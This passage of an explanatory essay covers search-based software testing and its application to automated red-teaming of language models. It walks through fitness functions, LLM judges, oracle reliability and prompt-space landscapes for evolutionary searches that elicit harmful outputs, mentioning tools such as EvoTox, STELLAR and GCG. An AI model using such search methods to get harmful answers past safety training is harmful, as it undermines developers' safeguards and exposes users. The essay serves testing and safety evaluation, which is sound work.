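# Search-based software testing and the automated search for rare harmful outputs of language models

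## Testing as a search problem

Search-based software testing uses an optimisation algorithm to generate test inputs for a program. The algorithm tries some inputs, scores how close each one came to a goal such as a crash, and uses the scores to choose what to try next. Software engineers have worked on this since the 1970s and have learned much about which scores work, where searches get stuck and when a successful test means less than it seems to. Researchers now run the same kind of search on large language models, with ordinary sentences as inputs and harmful answers as the failures. It is not obvious that the earlier lessons apply to these models, since a program that converses in English has little in common with one that sorts triangles by shape.

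### Inputs, failures and luck

A tester gives a program some input, such as a number, a file or a series of clicks, and examines the output. The program is called the system under test, a term that also covers language models. A failure is an output, such as a crash, a false result or a forbidden action, that is wrong by some standard. The test oracle is the procedure for determining whether an output is a failure.

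Yoo's lecture slides *Random Testing*, from the Korean university KAIST, give the example of a function meant to compute absolute values. The programmer forgot a minus sign, so the function correctly returns 5 for 5 but wrongly returns −5 for −5. About half of all inputs fail, so a handful of random numbers will very likely include one that does.

Random testing, which picks inputs by chance, takes little effort and avoids programmers' tendency to try what they expect to work. Yoo mentions a space mission system that was too complex for formal proof, where random tests found several faults. Arcuri, Iqbal and Briand, in a paper also titled *Random testing*, reviewed the long debate about the method and still judged it an essential tool.

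Random testing becomes slow when few inputs fail. Let S be the set of all possible inputs and F the subset that fails. An input picked uniformly at random fails with probability t = |F| / |S|, so finding the first failure takes 1/t tests on average. The chance of seeing at least one failure in k tests is 1 − (1 − t)^k. When t is 1/100, the first failure takes a manageable 100 tests on average, and 69 tests are enough half the time. When t is one in a million, a tester needs about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Yoo gives the extreme example of a function that fails only when its input, a 32-bit integer, is zero. Random testing needs more than four billion attempts on average to find that fault.

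Such cases occur in ordinary programs. McMinn's (2004) survey of the field's first decades, *Search-based Software Test Data Generation*, uses the example of a small program that classifies triangles by their side lengths. One part of the code runs only if all three sides are equal. Even with lengths limited to whole numbers from 1 to 100, a random triple meets that condition one time in 10,000.

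Random testing makes no use of near misses. Sides of 50, 50 and 51 come much closer to an equilateral triangle than sides of 12, 88 and 95, but a random tester discards both triples and draws a new one.

### The evolutionary loop

Hill climbing is the simplest way to use a near miss. The algorithm starts from a random input, scores its neighbours (the inputs one small change away), moves to one that scores better, and repeats. *Search-Based Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, traces one such climb, in which lower scores are better. The pair of numbers −67005 and 8742 scores 84,491. Subtracting one from each gives 84,490, subtracting one again gives 84,489, and the search continues slowly in that direction.

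A hill climber stops at the first peak it reaches, however low, and it stalls wherever all the neighbours score the same. McMinn describes several remedies. One is to restart from elsewhere. Another, simulated annealing, sometimes accepts a worse input, with probability e^(−δ/T), where δ is the loss in score and T is a "temperature" that the algorithm lowers as it runs. Evolutionary search takes a different route and works on many inputs at once. Its loop has five steps:

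1. Generate a starting population of inputs, at random or from examples that the tester supplies.
2. Execute the system under test on each input.
3. Score each run with a fitness function, the numerical measure of how close the input came to the goal.
4. Select parents from the population, favouring the inputs with better scores.
5. Vary the parents to make new inputs, and return to step 2 with the new population.

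The loop ends when some input reaches the goal or when the budget runs out.

The two kinds of variation are mutation, which makes a small random change to one input, and crossover, which combines two inputs. In McMinn's example of crossover, the parents are the triples (0, 255, 0) and (255, 0, 255), each written as 24 binary digits. Cutting both after the twelfth digit and swapping the tails produces (0, 240, 255) and (255, 15, 0), which mix features of both parents and also contain two numbers, 240 and 15, that neither parent had.

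If selection favours the best inputs too strongly, their descendants soon fill the population and the search settles early on one region. If it favours them too weakly, the search does little better than chance.

### From Korel to EvoMaster

*The Maturation of Search-Based Software Testing* (Cohen, 2019) traces the field to work by Miller and Spooner in 1976. They chose one path through a program, made a copy containing only that path, and replaced each condition on it with a number measuring how close the input came to satisfying that condition. They then used standard numerical methods to adjust the input and bring it closer to satisfying them all.

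More than a decade passed before anyone built on this. Korel (1990), in *Automated Software Test Data Generation*, ran the program itself instead of a stripped copy. Whenever execution left the intended path, Korel's method computed the branch distance, a measure of how far the program's condition was from taking the desired branch, then adjusted the input variables one at a time to reduce it. Korel's worked example has 103 input variables, an array of 100 numbers and three settings. Small changes to any of the first 38 array elements don't affect the branch distance. A small increase in the 39th reduces it slightly, so the search makes a larger move in the same direction, adding 100, and execution takes the desired branch.

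The carmaker DaimlerChrysler was using search-based testing by the late 1990s, according to Cohen. Facebook later used a search-based tool called Sapienz to test its mobile apps. Two research tools matter more here because much of the field's evidence comes from them.

EvoSuite generates unit tests, which exercise one component at a time, for Java programs. Earlier tools targeted one branch of the code at a time. In *Evolutionary Generation of Whole Test Suites*, Fraser and Arcuri (2011) argued that some branches are far harder to reach than others and some are impossible, so a tool can use up its search effort on branches it is unlikely to reach. EvoSuite instead evolves a population of whole test suites and scores each one by its total progress towards all branches. On five open-source libraries and one industrial program, this reached up to 18 times the coverage of the one-branch-at-a-time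 approach, with suites up to 44% smaller. EvoSuite cannot determine what a class should do, so it proposes statements about what the code currently does, and a developer has to check whether that behaviour is correct (Fraser and Arcuri, 2011, *EvoSuite*).

EvoMaster generates tests for whole web services, as EvoSuite does for classes. Each test is a sequence of requests to the service, and a "server error" code in the reply can serve as the oracle. Arcuri (2019) reports that EvoMaster found 38 distinct bugs in three services of between 2,000 and 10,000 lines of code. The tests exercised only 20% to 40% of the statements, mainly because the services relied on databases that the search could not yet handle.

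Volkswagen has used EvoMaster since 2023. Arcuri, Poth and colleagues (2026) write in *Fuzzing REST APIs in Industry* that the engineers there most needed a way to help the tool, for instance by giving it the identifiers of users who exist in the test database. The automatic tests were still not as good as handwritten ones.

### Fuzzing and gradient descent

The Volkswagen paper calls EvoMaster a "search-based fuzzer", and the terms "fuzzing" and "search-based testing" do overlap in use. Fuzzing means generating tests automatically, typically with random or unexpected inputs, to provoke crashes and expose security holes. The Fuzzing Book's *Part II* orders fuzzing methods by how much guidance they use. Mutation-based fuzzing alters existing inputs and can steer them towards code that no test has reached. Greybox fuzzing adds statistical estimates of where bugs are likely, and search-based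 fuzzing adds optimisation algorithms. Wienczkowski (2026), in *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing*, puts fuzzing and search-based testing in one family because both refine inputs with feedback from earlier runs.

A fuzzer generates a wide variety of inputs to see what breaks, whereas a search has a stated target and needs a graded score that measures how close each input comes to it.

Training a neural network is also optimisation guided by a score, but it changes the model, whereas search-based testing changes the input and leaves the system as it is. Gradient descent, the usual training method, works out which direction to change each of the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to reduce the error on the training data, then shifts them all a little. Search-based testing can work without gradients. Korel chose methods that only compare one score with another because they do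 not require the score to be smooth or even continuous. Some attacks on language models do compute gradients for the prompt, but this requires access to the model's parameters. A tester who can only send messages and read replies has to rely on scores.

### Language models as systems under test

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and generates an answer in fragments of about a word or less. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, such as 199 harmless ones followed by a harmful one, so a single run is not enough to determine whether the prompt "fails".

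Developers first train a model to predict text from a very large collection of writing, then train it further to follow instructions. This later stage includes safety training, which teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests. Safety training removes most of the easy failures, because the model will then usually refuse a bluntly harmful request. The remaining failures tend to depend on unusual wording or on an unlucky random sample from the model's possible outputs.

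The quantity of interest is then the failure probability, which is the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution, such as the messages customers send, yields a failure when answered once. If this probability is one in ten million, a service that answers 100 million messages a day will produce about ten harmful answers daily. A tester who samples 10,000 messages at random has a one-in-a-thousand chance of seeing at least one.

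Harmful text does not produce an error code, so testers usually rely on a judge, a classifier or second language model that scores outputs for harm. An evolutionary search can then run on prompts much as it does on numbers. The population consists of prompts, mutation replaces a word or has another model rephrase a sentence, and the judge's score serves as the fitness. The tools EvoTox and STELLAR work along these lines.

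### The transfer argument

None of this guarantees that the loop will work on a chatbot as it does on a Java class. The argument for expecting it to work depends on five premises.

1. A computable score rises as an input nears a failure.
2. Small changes to an input change the score by small amounts.
3. Covering a finite list of items shows what remains untested.
4. The failures that the search finds are real and general.
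5. Those failures are evidence about failures too rare to meet by chance.

If all five premises hold, a developer can run the loop on a language model and use what it finds to draw conclusions about how the model will behave in use. But some premises can hold when others fail. A search might produce harmful outputs on demand, as expected from premises 1 and 2, without helping the developer estimate how often users will encounter them.

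Search-based software testing is founded on Premise 1. The Fuzzing Book describes it as estimating which of several inputs is closer to the one the tester is looking for. In ordinary programs, that estimate comes from the conditions in the code. In a language model, it would have to come from something like the judge's harm ratings. A prompt whose answer is rated four out of ten should be closer to one that produces a seriously harmful answer than a prompt whose answer is rated one.

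Premise 2 is that neighbouring candidates usually have similar scores. McMinn notes that a good encoding places similar solutions next to each other, which standard binary can fail to do. It writes 7 as 0111 and 8 as 1000, so a search that flips one digit at a time cannot get from one to the other in a single step. Gray code writes them as 0100 and 1100, which differ by only one digit. For prompts, the premise requires that changing a word or rephrasing a sentence usually affects the score only slightly.

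Premise 3 comes from measuring coverage. A coverage criterion is a finite list of items that tests should exercise, such as the branches of a program. Any item not yet exercised points to untested code. For a language model, the list might contain categories of harm or parts of the network.

Premise 4 requires that a failure be both real and general. A failure is real if the oracle was right to call it a failure and the result holds when checked again. It is general if it reflects a weakness that also affects other inputs. In conventional software, a developer can often trace a failure to a faulty line, and repairing that line fixes the failure for every input that triggered it. With a language model, the evidence of generality has to come from elsewhere, such as similar prompts that also fail.

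The share of inputs that fail directly estimates the failure probability when the inputs are drawn at random from a stated distribution, but not when a search picks them because they look likely to fail. Premise 5 is that the failures a search finds still carry information about how often the system fails in use, including in ways too rare to appear in a random sample of practical size.

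## Fitness functions and test oracles

Search-based testing guides its search with a fitness function, a computable score that is assumed to rise as an input nears a failure. A tester also needs a test oracle to decide whether a result is a failure. In ordinary software testing, the two usually come from different sources. Tools that search for harmful language model outputs often use a single judge for both, although a judge can be good at one and bad at the other.

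### Steering and deciding

*STELLAR* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) defines a search problem as a system under test, a set D of possible inputs, a fitness function F and an oracle O. F gives each input one or more numbers based on the system's response. O maps those numbers to 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

The search only compares values of F with each other, so the exact values hardly matter as long as the more promising of two inputs usually gets the better score. This has to hold even among inputs that don't fail, because the search has nothing else to compare until it finds the first failure. An oracle doesn't need to distinguish between these inputs. If a system gives a million harmless answers, a perfect oracle returns a million zeros, and a search that used them as its fitness would do no better than random testing.

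A misleading fitness function wastes the search budget, but errors in the oracle make the results themselves wrong, because harmless answers are reported as failures or real failures are missed.

Sorokin and colleagues tested several language models as judges on 1,000 question-and-answer pairs from a public safety dataset. They asked each model for a yes-or-no safety verdict and, separately, for a score between 0 (unsafe) and 1 (safe). They compared the models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe answers that are flagged). DeepSeek-V3 had the highest F1 on verdicts, 0.80, but the lowest on scores, 0.40. GPT-4o-mini reached 0.79 on both, so the researchers used its scores to guide the search and its verdicts to decide afterwards which tests had failed.

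Even a good F1 doesn't establish Premise 1. F1 measures how well a score separates safe answers from unsafe ones, but the search depends on whether a safe answer scored 0.7 is closer to a failure than one scored 0.9, which F1 doesn't measure.

### Branch distance

For conventional programs the standard fitness function starts from Korel's branch distance. Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2025), in *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*, illustrate it with a function that prints one message if x == 42 and another message otherwise. The distance is

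d(x) = |x − 42|

An input of 50 has a distance of 8, 49 has a distance of 7, and 42 has a distance of 0. The function prints the same message for 50 and five million, so a tester who saw only the output could not tell which was closer to 42. Testing tools get this information from inside the program by instrumentation, which means adding code next to each condition to record the values it compares, as The Fuzzing Book explains.

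Other conditions have similar formulas. For the condition a > 0, the distance is 0 − a + 1 whenever a is not positive. Without the offset of 1, a = 0 would have a distance of zero even though 0 > 0 is false. If two conditions must both hold, the tool adds their distances, and if either is enough, it takes the smaller distance. The triangle program described earlier needs a == b and b == c for an equilateral triangle. Sides of 50, 50 and 51 therefore have a distance of 0 + 1 = 1, and sides of 12, 88 and 95 have a distance of 76 + 7 = 83.

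Much code sits behind several conditions. Suppose the target runs only if a > 0 and then, inside that branch, only if b == 42. An input that fails the first condition never reaches the second, so the second yields no distance to measure. Search tools deal with this by adding the approach level, which counts the conditions that still lie between the target and the point where execution turned away. The full fitness, where lower is better, is

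fitness = approach level + d / (d + 1)

With a = −3, execution diverges at the first condition with one more remaining, so the approach level is 1. The distance is 0 − (−3) + 1 = 4, and the fitness is 1 + 4/5 = 1.8. With a = 5 and b = 40, execution reaches the last condition, so the approach level is 0. The distance is 2, and the fitness is 2/3.

Dividing d by d + 1 normalises the distance to a value below 1. For a = 5 and b = 1,000, the distance is 958. Without normalisation, this input would score 958 and a = −3 would score 1 + 4 = 5, so the search would discard the input that had already passed the first condition. With normalisation, the scores are about 0.999 and 1.8, so the search correctly keeps that input.

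Arcuri (2013), in *It Really Does Matter How You Normalise the Branch Distance*, found several flaws in the normalisation function that most researchers then used and proposed a simpler one. Lecture slides from COINSE, a software engineering group at KAIST, compare two candidates, 1 − α^(−d) and d/(d + β). The formula above is the second with β = 1. If α is 1.001, ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds the first formula to exactly 1 when d is 40,000 or more, so the search can no longer tell those inputs apart, while the second formula still distinguishes them. The slides also work out the effect on simulated annealing, which depends on how much each step worsens the score. As the distance grows, the loss from a small step in the wrong direction shrinks exponentially under the first formula but only as roughly the inverse square of the distance under the second.

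Branch distance satisfies Premise 1 about as well as any score could, but it measures nearness to taking a branch, which is not itself a failure. It can change even when the output stays the same, and it reaches zero exactly when the program takes the branch. Some failures do have a condition that a tester can write down. A division by zero happens when the denominator equals 0, so the size of the denominator directly measures nearness to that failure. For most faults, nobody can write the condition without already knowing about the fault. The tool then looks for code that no test has executed, and someone still has to decide whether that code did the right thing. Vogl, Schweikl and Fraser point out in *Encoding the Certainty of Boolean Variables to Improve the Guidance* that branch distance also gives no guidance when a condition depends on a Boolean variable, which is only ever true or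 false.

### Scores for harmful text

A language model's code has no condition that checks whether an answer is harmful, so testers have to compute scores from the answer itself or from the probabilities that produced it. Some of these scores change as a prompt gets closer to causing a failure. Others only grade harm once it has appeared, so they do little to guide a search that hasn't found any yet.

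EvoTox, presented in *How Toxic Can You Get?* (Corbo, Bancale and colleagues, 2025), uses Perspective, a commercial toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit that rates a text between 0 and 1 in six categories such as insult, profanity and threat. The average or the maximum of the six ratings serves as the fitness, and the same classifier serves as the oracle. Perspective's developers calibrated its ratings as levels of confidence, so roughly three in ten texts rated 0.3 are toxic. Because a rating measures confidence rather than severity, a mild but unmistakable insult can outscore a veiled threat. The rating also doesn't measure whether similar prompts would produce worse answers, so a search that climbs this score has to assume that prompts with borderline answers are close to prompts with clearly toxic ones. That is plausible for rudeness, which varies by degree.

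A judge's graded rating looks more like a distance, since it runs in steps from harmless to fully harmful, but some of those steps apply only once the output is already harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of how reliable such judges are, human labellers used a scale from 1 to 5: explicit refusal, indirect refusal, partial compliance, compliance with reservations and full compliance. The study counts level 3 and above as harmful, so only the step from 1 to 2 comes before a failure, and the other steps measure its severity. A well-trained model refuses most harmful requests outright, so nearly all of a search's early candidates are rated 1 and the search cannot rank them. A finer scale, say 0 to 100, helps only if the judge's ratings of refusals actually reflect how close the model came to answering.

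Severity and nearness do coincide for some failures. Sorokin and colleagues also tested a navigation assistant for BMW cars, which a driver might ask for an Italian restaurant rated at least 4. Their fitness function measures how well the returned venue matches the requested properties, giving double weight to the type of venue. Under their oracle, a match below 0.75 is a failure. An answer that scores 0.8 is nearly a failure, because a slightly worse match would be one. Harm that consists of revealing a single fact, such as a private address, has no such intermediate stages.

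Some tools adjust the score when the model refuses. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, take a moderation tool's score for one category and multiply it by 0.85 if the answer is a refusal. Their program identifies refusals by their length (one to four sentences), their final punctuation and a match with one of 78 stock patterns. A refusal with a raw score of 0.10 drops to 0.085, which puts it below a compliant answer that scores 0.09 but above one that scores 0.08. The penalty changes the order only when two scores were already close. It corrects for refusals that gain points through their wording, but it treats firm and hesitant refusals alike, so it adds no information about which prompt is closer to success.

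The score that most resembles branch distance is the model's probability of producing a specified output. If the output is 20 fragments long and the model gives each fragment a probability of 0.1, the whole output has a probability of 10^−20. If a change to the prompt raises each fragment's probability to 0.2, the total rises to about 10^−14. In practice, nobody sampling answers would see the output in either case, but the score has improved about a millionfold. Like branch distance, it can therefore guide a search while every sampled answer is still a refusal.

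Scoring prompts by the likelihood of a specified output has two drawbacks. The tester needs the model's internal probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide, and the specified output is only a proxy for harm. GCG, an attack from 2023, searches for a prompt that makes an affirmative reply more likely, but a reply can begin affirmatively and still be harmless or useless, and a harmful reply can begin in many other ways. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tracked several attacks during optimisation and found no clear rise in how harmful people considered the outputs. The labellers saw only outputs that an automatic judge had already flagged, so later prompts may still have produced flagged outputs more often. Even so, a better score did not reliably indicate a more harmful output.

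A tester with access only to the text could instead send each prompt 200 times and use the share of harmful answers as the score. This is the most literal measure of nearness to failure, because it estimates the prompt's chance of causing one. But the repeated queries are expensive, and the score is zero for almost every prompt whose chance is one in 10,000. So for testers who can only send messages and read replies, Premise 1 holds mainly once the search has reached prompts whose answers are already borderline.

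### The oracle problem

The search also needs a test oracle to decide which of the outputs it finds are failures. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a partial function from what the tester did and observed to true (acceptable) or false. It is partial because the oracle may have no verdict for some cases. They compare it with the ground truth, an imaginary oracle that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is acceptable, so that it misses no failures. It is complete if it accepts everything that is acceptable, so that it raises no false alarms. In general, no oracle is both sound and complete. Having only one of these properties doesn't make an oracle useful, since an oracle that rejects every output is sound and one that accepts every output is complete.

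The oracle problem is the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Barr and colleagues regard it as a bottleneck, because research on generating inputs has advanced much further than research on checking outputs. Of the 694 publications they collected from 1978 to 2012, 317 dealt with oracles based on a formal specification, 245 with oracles derived from other sources, such as earlier versions of a program or known relationships between its outputs, and 76 with "implicit" oracles, which look for obvious faults such as crashes. Formal specifications and implicit oracles don't carry over well to harmful text, because a harmful answer doesn't crash anything and the nearest thing to a specification is the developer's usage policy, which is written in ordinary language and needs interpretation.

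Metamorphic testing, which T.Y. Chen proposed in 1998, checks relationships between a program's outputs for related inputs. A tester may not know the sine of 1.234 to a hundred digits, but does know that sin(π − x) = sin(x). If the program gives different results for 1.234 and π − 1.234, at least one of them is wrong. Similarly, if a user searches a website for hotels in Sydney and then adds a price limit, the second search should return a subset of the first list, and the tester can check this without knowing which hotels belong on either list.

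For harmful text, the natural relation is that rewording or translating a request should not change whether the model agrees to it. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) comes close to testing this. It tested five models on requests in five surface forms, including English, Chinese and a mixture of languages, and found that testing with a single standard wording understates how much a model's safety depends on the form of the request.

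A violated metamorphic relation shows that a model's answers are inconsistent, but not which answer is wrong. A model can also satisfy the relation by helping with every version of a dangerous request. Because answers to the same prompt vary, the tester has to compare rates over many samples, and a difference between three and five harmful answers in 100 could easily be chance. The tester also needs a way to classify each answer as a refusal or not.

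In differential testing, testers give the same input to several programs that should do the same thing and investigate any disagreement. This has exposed bugs in C compilers and in the software that secures web connections. In both cases the programs implement a common standard, so a disagreement means that at least one of them deviates from it. A disagreement between chatbots from different companies may not indicate a fault, because the companies set different policies and one chatbot may refuse a medical question that another properly answers. Comparing two versions of the same model is more useful, because testers can check the requests that the old version refused and the new one fulfils, although this misses failures that both versions share.

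Both methods leave fewer answers to assess, but the remaining ones must still be assessed. Human assessment is too expensive for a search with thousands of candidates, so an automated judge does it instead.

### How well judges agree with people

Researchers usually validate a judge by having people label a sample of answers and counting how often the verdicts match. The raw percentage can flatter the judge. In *Single Canonical Prompts*, two judges from different companies agreed on 95.2% of 250 answers. But each flagged only about one answer in twelve as unsafe, so judges who gave out verdicts at random in those proportions would have agreed about 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

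κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.952 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or 0.67. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Recent judges do well by this measure on ordinary samples. In the same study, a person labelled 185 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the two agreed at a kappa of 0.86 on whether the model had complied unsafely. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two judges with three people on 80 examples and found kappas of 0.71 for the models' written reasoning and 0.74 for their final answers. The judges agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with one another. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) took the majority vote of three judges and reported about 94% agreement with people, on samples with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers in each language.

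Agreement falls where harm is harder to recognise. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found judges better at spotting explicit content such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental health counselling, a judge agreed with two experts on 78% to 87% of answers, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. The judge caught more than nine in ten of the answers that the experts considered harmful, so the low kappa reflects its difficulty in classifying the rest. In a check against 600 human labels, the automatic evaluator for the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) missed 23.6% of successful attacks, with miss rates of 33% in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity. The false alarm rate was below 3% for every tested model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, where it was 4.6%.

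A search needs graded scores, and there is less evidence on those. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared a judge with native speakers of several languages and found consistently higher agreement on a safe-or-unsafe verdict than on a graded scale. Some of that gap is inevitable, since a finer scale leaves more room to disagree. *Chain of Risk* found higher agreement on a five-point scale, with exact matches on 85% of reasoning texts and 87% of final answers. Neither result shows that graded scores are accurate at the harmless end of the scale, where a search spends most of its time.

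*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the most pessimistic measurements. Its researchers ran several attacks on four openly available models and kept only the outputs that one automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of these outputs and found 1,437 (about 22%) to be harmful. At that precision, an attack that appears to succeed on 80 out of 100 requests would really succeed on about 18.

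The researchers next gave four other judges a selection of 2,746 outputs, half harmful and half harmless. Accuracy was often close to 50%. For one judge they also calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful output gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Across the attacks on one model, this area ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, where 0.5 is what random scoring would give. This figure bears directly on Premise 1 because it depends only on how well the judge ranks outputs, and a fitness function only has to rank them.

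These outputs were selected in a way that made them hard to judge. One judge had already flagged all of them, which excluded the plain refusals that any judge gets right and kept the harmless outputs most likely to fool a judge. The results are therefore compatible with a kappa of 0.86 on a broader sample. They show how judges perform on outputs counted as successful attacks, which are the ones that matter when reporting the findings of a search. The four judges were also older, specialised classifiers, and current general-purpose models may do better.

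People who label answers also work from different definitions of harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts an answer as harmful if the model went along with the request, even if the instructions would never work. The *AI Security Leaderboard* requires an answer specific enough for an expert to assess. *When Safety Speaks a Language* told its judges to treat incoherent answers as safe. The same useless but willing answer could count as harmful in one study and safe in another, and a judge validated under one definition may do poorly under another. In this case, Barr and colleagues' ground truth is partly the tester's choice.

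### Rare failures and false alarms

When failures are rare, most of a judge's alarms can be false even if the judge agrees well with people. Suppose 100 of 100,000 answers are true failures, and the judge catches 90% of failures (its sensitivity) but wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers. It then flags 90 failures and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless answers, so only about 4% of its 2,088 alarms are right.

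The general formula, with failure share p, sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, is

precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

The *AI Security Leaderboard* evaluator detected 76.4% of successful attacks. If its false-positive rate were 3%, about 74% of its alarms would be correct on a benchmark where one answer in ten is a failure, but only about 2.5% would be correct where one in 1,000 is. An evaluator that works well on a benchmark with many successful attacks can therefore be nearly useless for counting failures in everyday traffic. For half its alarms to be correct at one failure in 1,000, an evaluator with 90% sensitivity would need a false-positive rate below 0.1%. At one failure in a million, the rate would have to be below one in a million.

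A search changes these proportions. If it works, a larger share of the answers it finds are true failures, but it also tends to accumulate the judge's errors because it keeps whatever scores well.

Requiring a second judge to agree would greatly reduce false alarms if the judges made their errors independently. Two such judges with the figures above would both flag only 0.04% of harmless answers, and 67% of the answers they both flagged would be harmful. Barr and colleagues similarly note that when an oracle gives random verdicts, a tester can get as close to certainty as desired through repetition, as long as each verdict is noticeably more reliable than a coin toss. But repetition only removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong, and when three of the four misjudged an output, the fourth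 usually did too.

Checking the flagged answers by hand is more dependable. In the example, a person who reads only those answers finds one true failure for every 23 read, compared with one for every 1,000 without the judge. But they never see the ten failures that the judge missed, so they can't learn what those failures have in common.

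## Fitness landscapes of programs and prompts

Premise 2 is that small changes to an input cause small changes in its score. A search relies on this when it varies a promising input, because the variants are only worth trying if they tend to score about as well as their parent. Researchers picture this as a fitness landscape, a metaphor the biologist Sewall Wright introduced in 1932, in which the search moves over ground whose height is the score.

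A search needs scores that vary across the landscape but are similar among neighbouring inputs. Similarity among neighbours is not enough on its own, because if every input has the same score, the search has no differences to guide it.

### What counts as a neighbour

Formally, a fitness landscape is a triple (X, N, f). X is the set of inputs. The neighbourhood N maps each input x to the inputs that the search's change operator can produce from it in one step. The fitness function f assigns each input a number.

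Hills and valleys depend on N as much as on f. In the earlier example, the condition is x == 42 and the score is the distance |x − 42|. If N adds or subtracts 1, every number except 42 has a neighbour with a better score, so a hill climber reaches the target from anywhere. If N instead flips one binary digit, with the program and the score unchanged, a hill climber can get stuck. The number 41 is 101001 in binary, and its neighbours are 40, 43, 45, 33, 57, 9 and some larger numbers. None of them is closer to 42 than 41 is, so a hill climber that arrives at 41 stops there.

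Numbers at least have an obvious neighbourhood to start from, whereas sentences have several, and the choice among them determines which sentences count as near each other. Suppose a tester of a railway company's chatbot starts from the question "Can I take my cat on the train?"

One option is for the search to edit a prompt one character at a time. Changing one letter turns "Can I take my cat on the train?" into "Can I take my car on the train?", which is a different question with a different answer. Most other single-letter changes produce misspellings. Character edits therefore make neighbours of prompts that are spelled alike, whether or not they mean the same thing.

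Another option is to have a second language model rewrite the sentence. It might produce "Are cats allowed on trains?", which keeps the meaning but is more than a dozen character edits away from the original. The same request can give a different sentence each time, so N becomes a probability distribution over texts instead of a fixed list. This distribution changes if the tester switches to another rewriting model or words the instruction differently.

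A tester can also search over a vector of features, such as (animal = cat, vehicle = train, language = English), and use a template or a model to turn each vector into a sentence, here "Can I take my cat on the train?" Changing one feature gives "Can I take my cat on the ferry?" or "Puis-je prendre mon chat dans le train ?" The French version is one step away although it shares hardly any words with the original. The vectors one change away form a neighbourhood small enough to list in full, but the search cannot reach a sentence that the features do not describe, such as a complaint about a cat already on board.

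The best neighbourhood for the search depends on the failures. The chatbot will probably treat the two English questions about cats alike and the question about cars differently, so rewriting should give smoother scores than character edits. But if the chatbot's failures came from odd spellings, a rewriting model would correct the spellings that triggered them.

Researchers often measure how far a rewrite has moved with an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure is cosine distance:

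D(p₁, p₂) = 1 − E(p₁)·E(p₂) / (‖E(p₁)‖ ‖E(p₂)‖)

where E(p) is the embedding of prompt p. Identical embeddings have a distance of 0. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) applies this distance to prompts that a language model evolves, where any non-empty text counts as a valid candidate. Embedding distance does not define N, however. Two prompts can lie close together in the embedding although the rewriting model would almost never turn one into the other.

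*Beyond Magic Words* (2025) treats a prompt's paraphrases as its neighbours and calls the landscape sharp where a slight rewording makes the result much worse. Such sharpness directly violates Premise 2. The paper proposes a method that searches for prompts whose paraphrases also do well. Testers have a similar reason to look for failures that persist across paraphrases, since a failure that disappears at the first paraphrase is harder to find and less informative about the system.

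### Measuring a landscape by walking through it

The search space X is nearly always too large to evaluate in full, so researchers sample it with a random walk. They start from a random input, apply the change operator k times without regard to fitness, and record the fitness after each change. The measures below describe the resulting sequence f₁, f₂, …, f_k.

Autocorrelation compares scores that lie s steps apart:

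r(s) = Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ⁻ˢ (fᵢ − f̄)(fᵢ₊ₛ − f̄) / Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ (fᵢ − f̄)²

where f̄ is the mean score of the walk. A value near 1 means that neighbouring points have similar scores, and a value near 0 means that they are unrelated, which is what ruggedness refers to.

Two further measures describe neutrality, the extent of plateaus. Sahin and colleagues compute neutrality distance as ND = t/k, where t is the length of the longest stretch of equal scores, and neutrality volume as NV = z/k, where z is the number of separate stretches. A flat landscape has a high neutrality distance and a low neutrality volume.

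For example, in the six-point walk 0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.7, 0.7, the longest stretch of equal scores has two points, so ND = 2/6, or about 0.33. The walk has three stretches, so NV = 3/6 = 0.5. The mean score is 0.4, and the autocorrelation for s = 1 is 0.10/0.28, or about 0.36.

Autocorrelation is easy to misread when plateaus are common. If a walk of 1,000 points scores 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, its autocorrelation at one step is above 0.99. This suggests a gentle slope, but the score changes only once and gives a search no guidance anywhere else. If the score is 0 everywhere except for a single 1, the autocorrelation is practically 0, which suggests ruggedness even though the landscape is flat almost everywhere. Distinguishing these cases from real slopes and real ruggedness requires the neutrality measures.

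Three more measures come from information theory. They record only whether the score rose, fell or stayed level at each step, not by how much. Information content measures the variety among pairs of successive steps that differ, such as a rise followed by a fall, and is high when the walk crosses many peaks. Partial information content is the number of changes of direction that remain after level steps and repetitions are removed, as a share of the walk's length. Density-basin information measures the variety among pairs of successive steps that are the same. All three depend on a threshold ε, below which a change counts as level. Sahin and colleagues set ε to 0, so even the smallest change counted. This is reasonable for a program that returns the same score every time, but would not suit a language model.

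### Why program landscapes are mostly flat

Albunian, Fraser and Sudholt (2020), in *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in Unit Test Generation*, used EvoSuite's mutation operator to take 30 walks of 1,000 steps through each of 331 Java classes. Each branch of a class has its own fitness function, so the same walk crosses a separate landscape for each branch.

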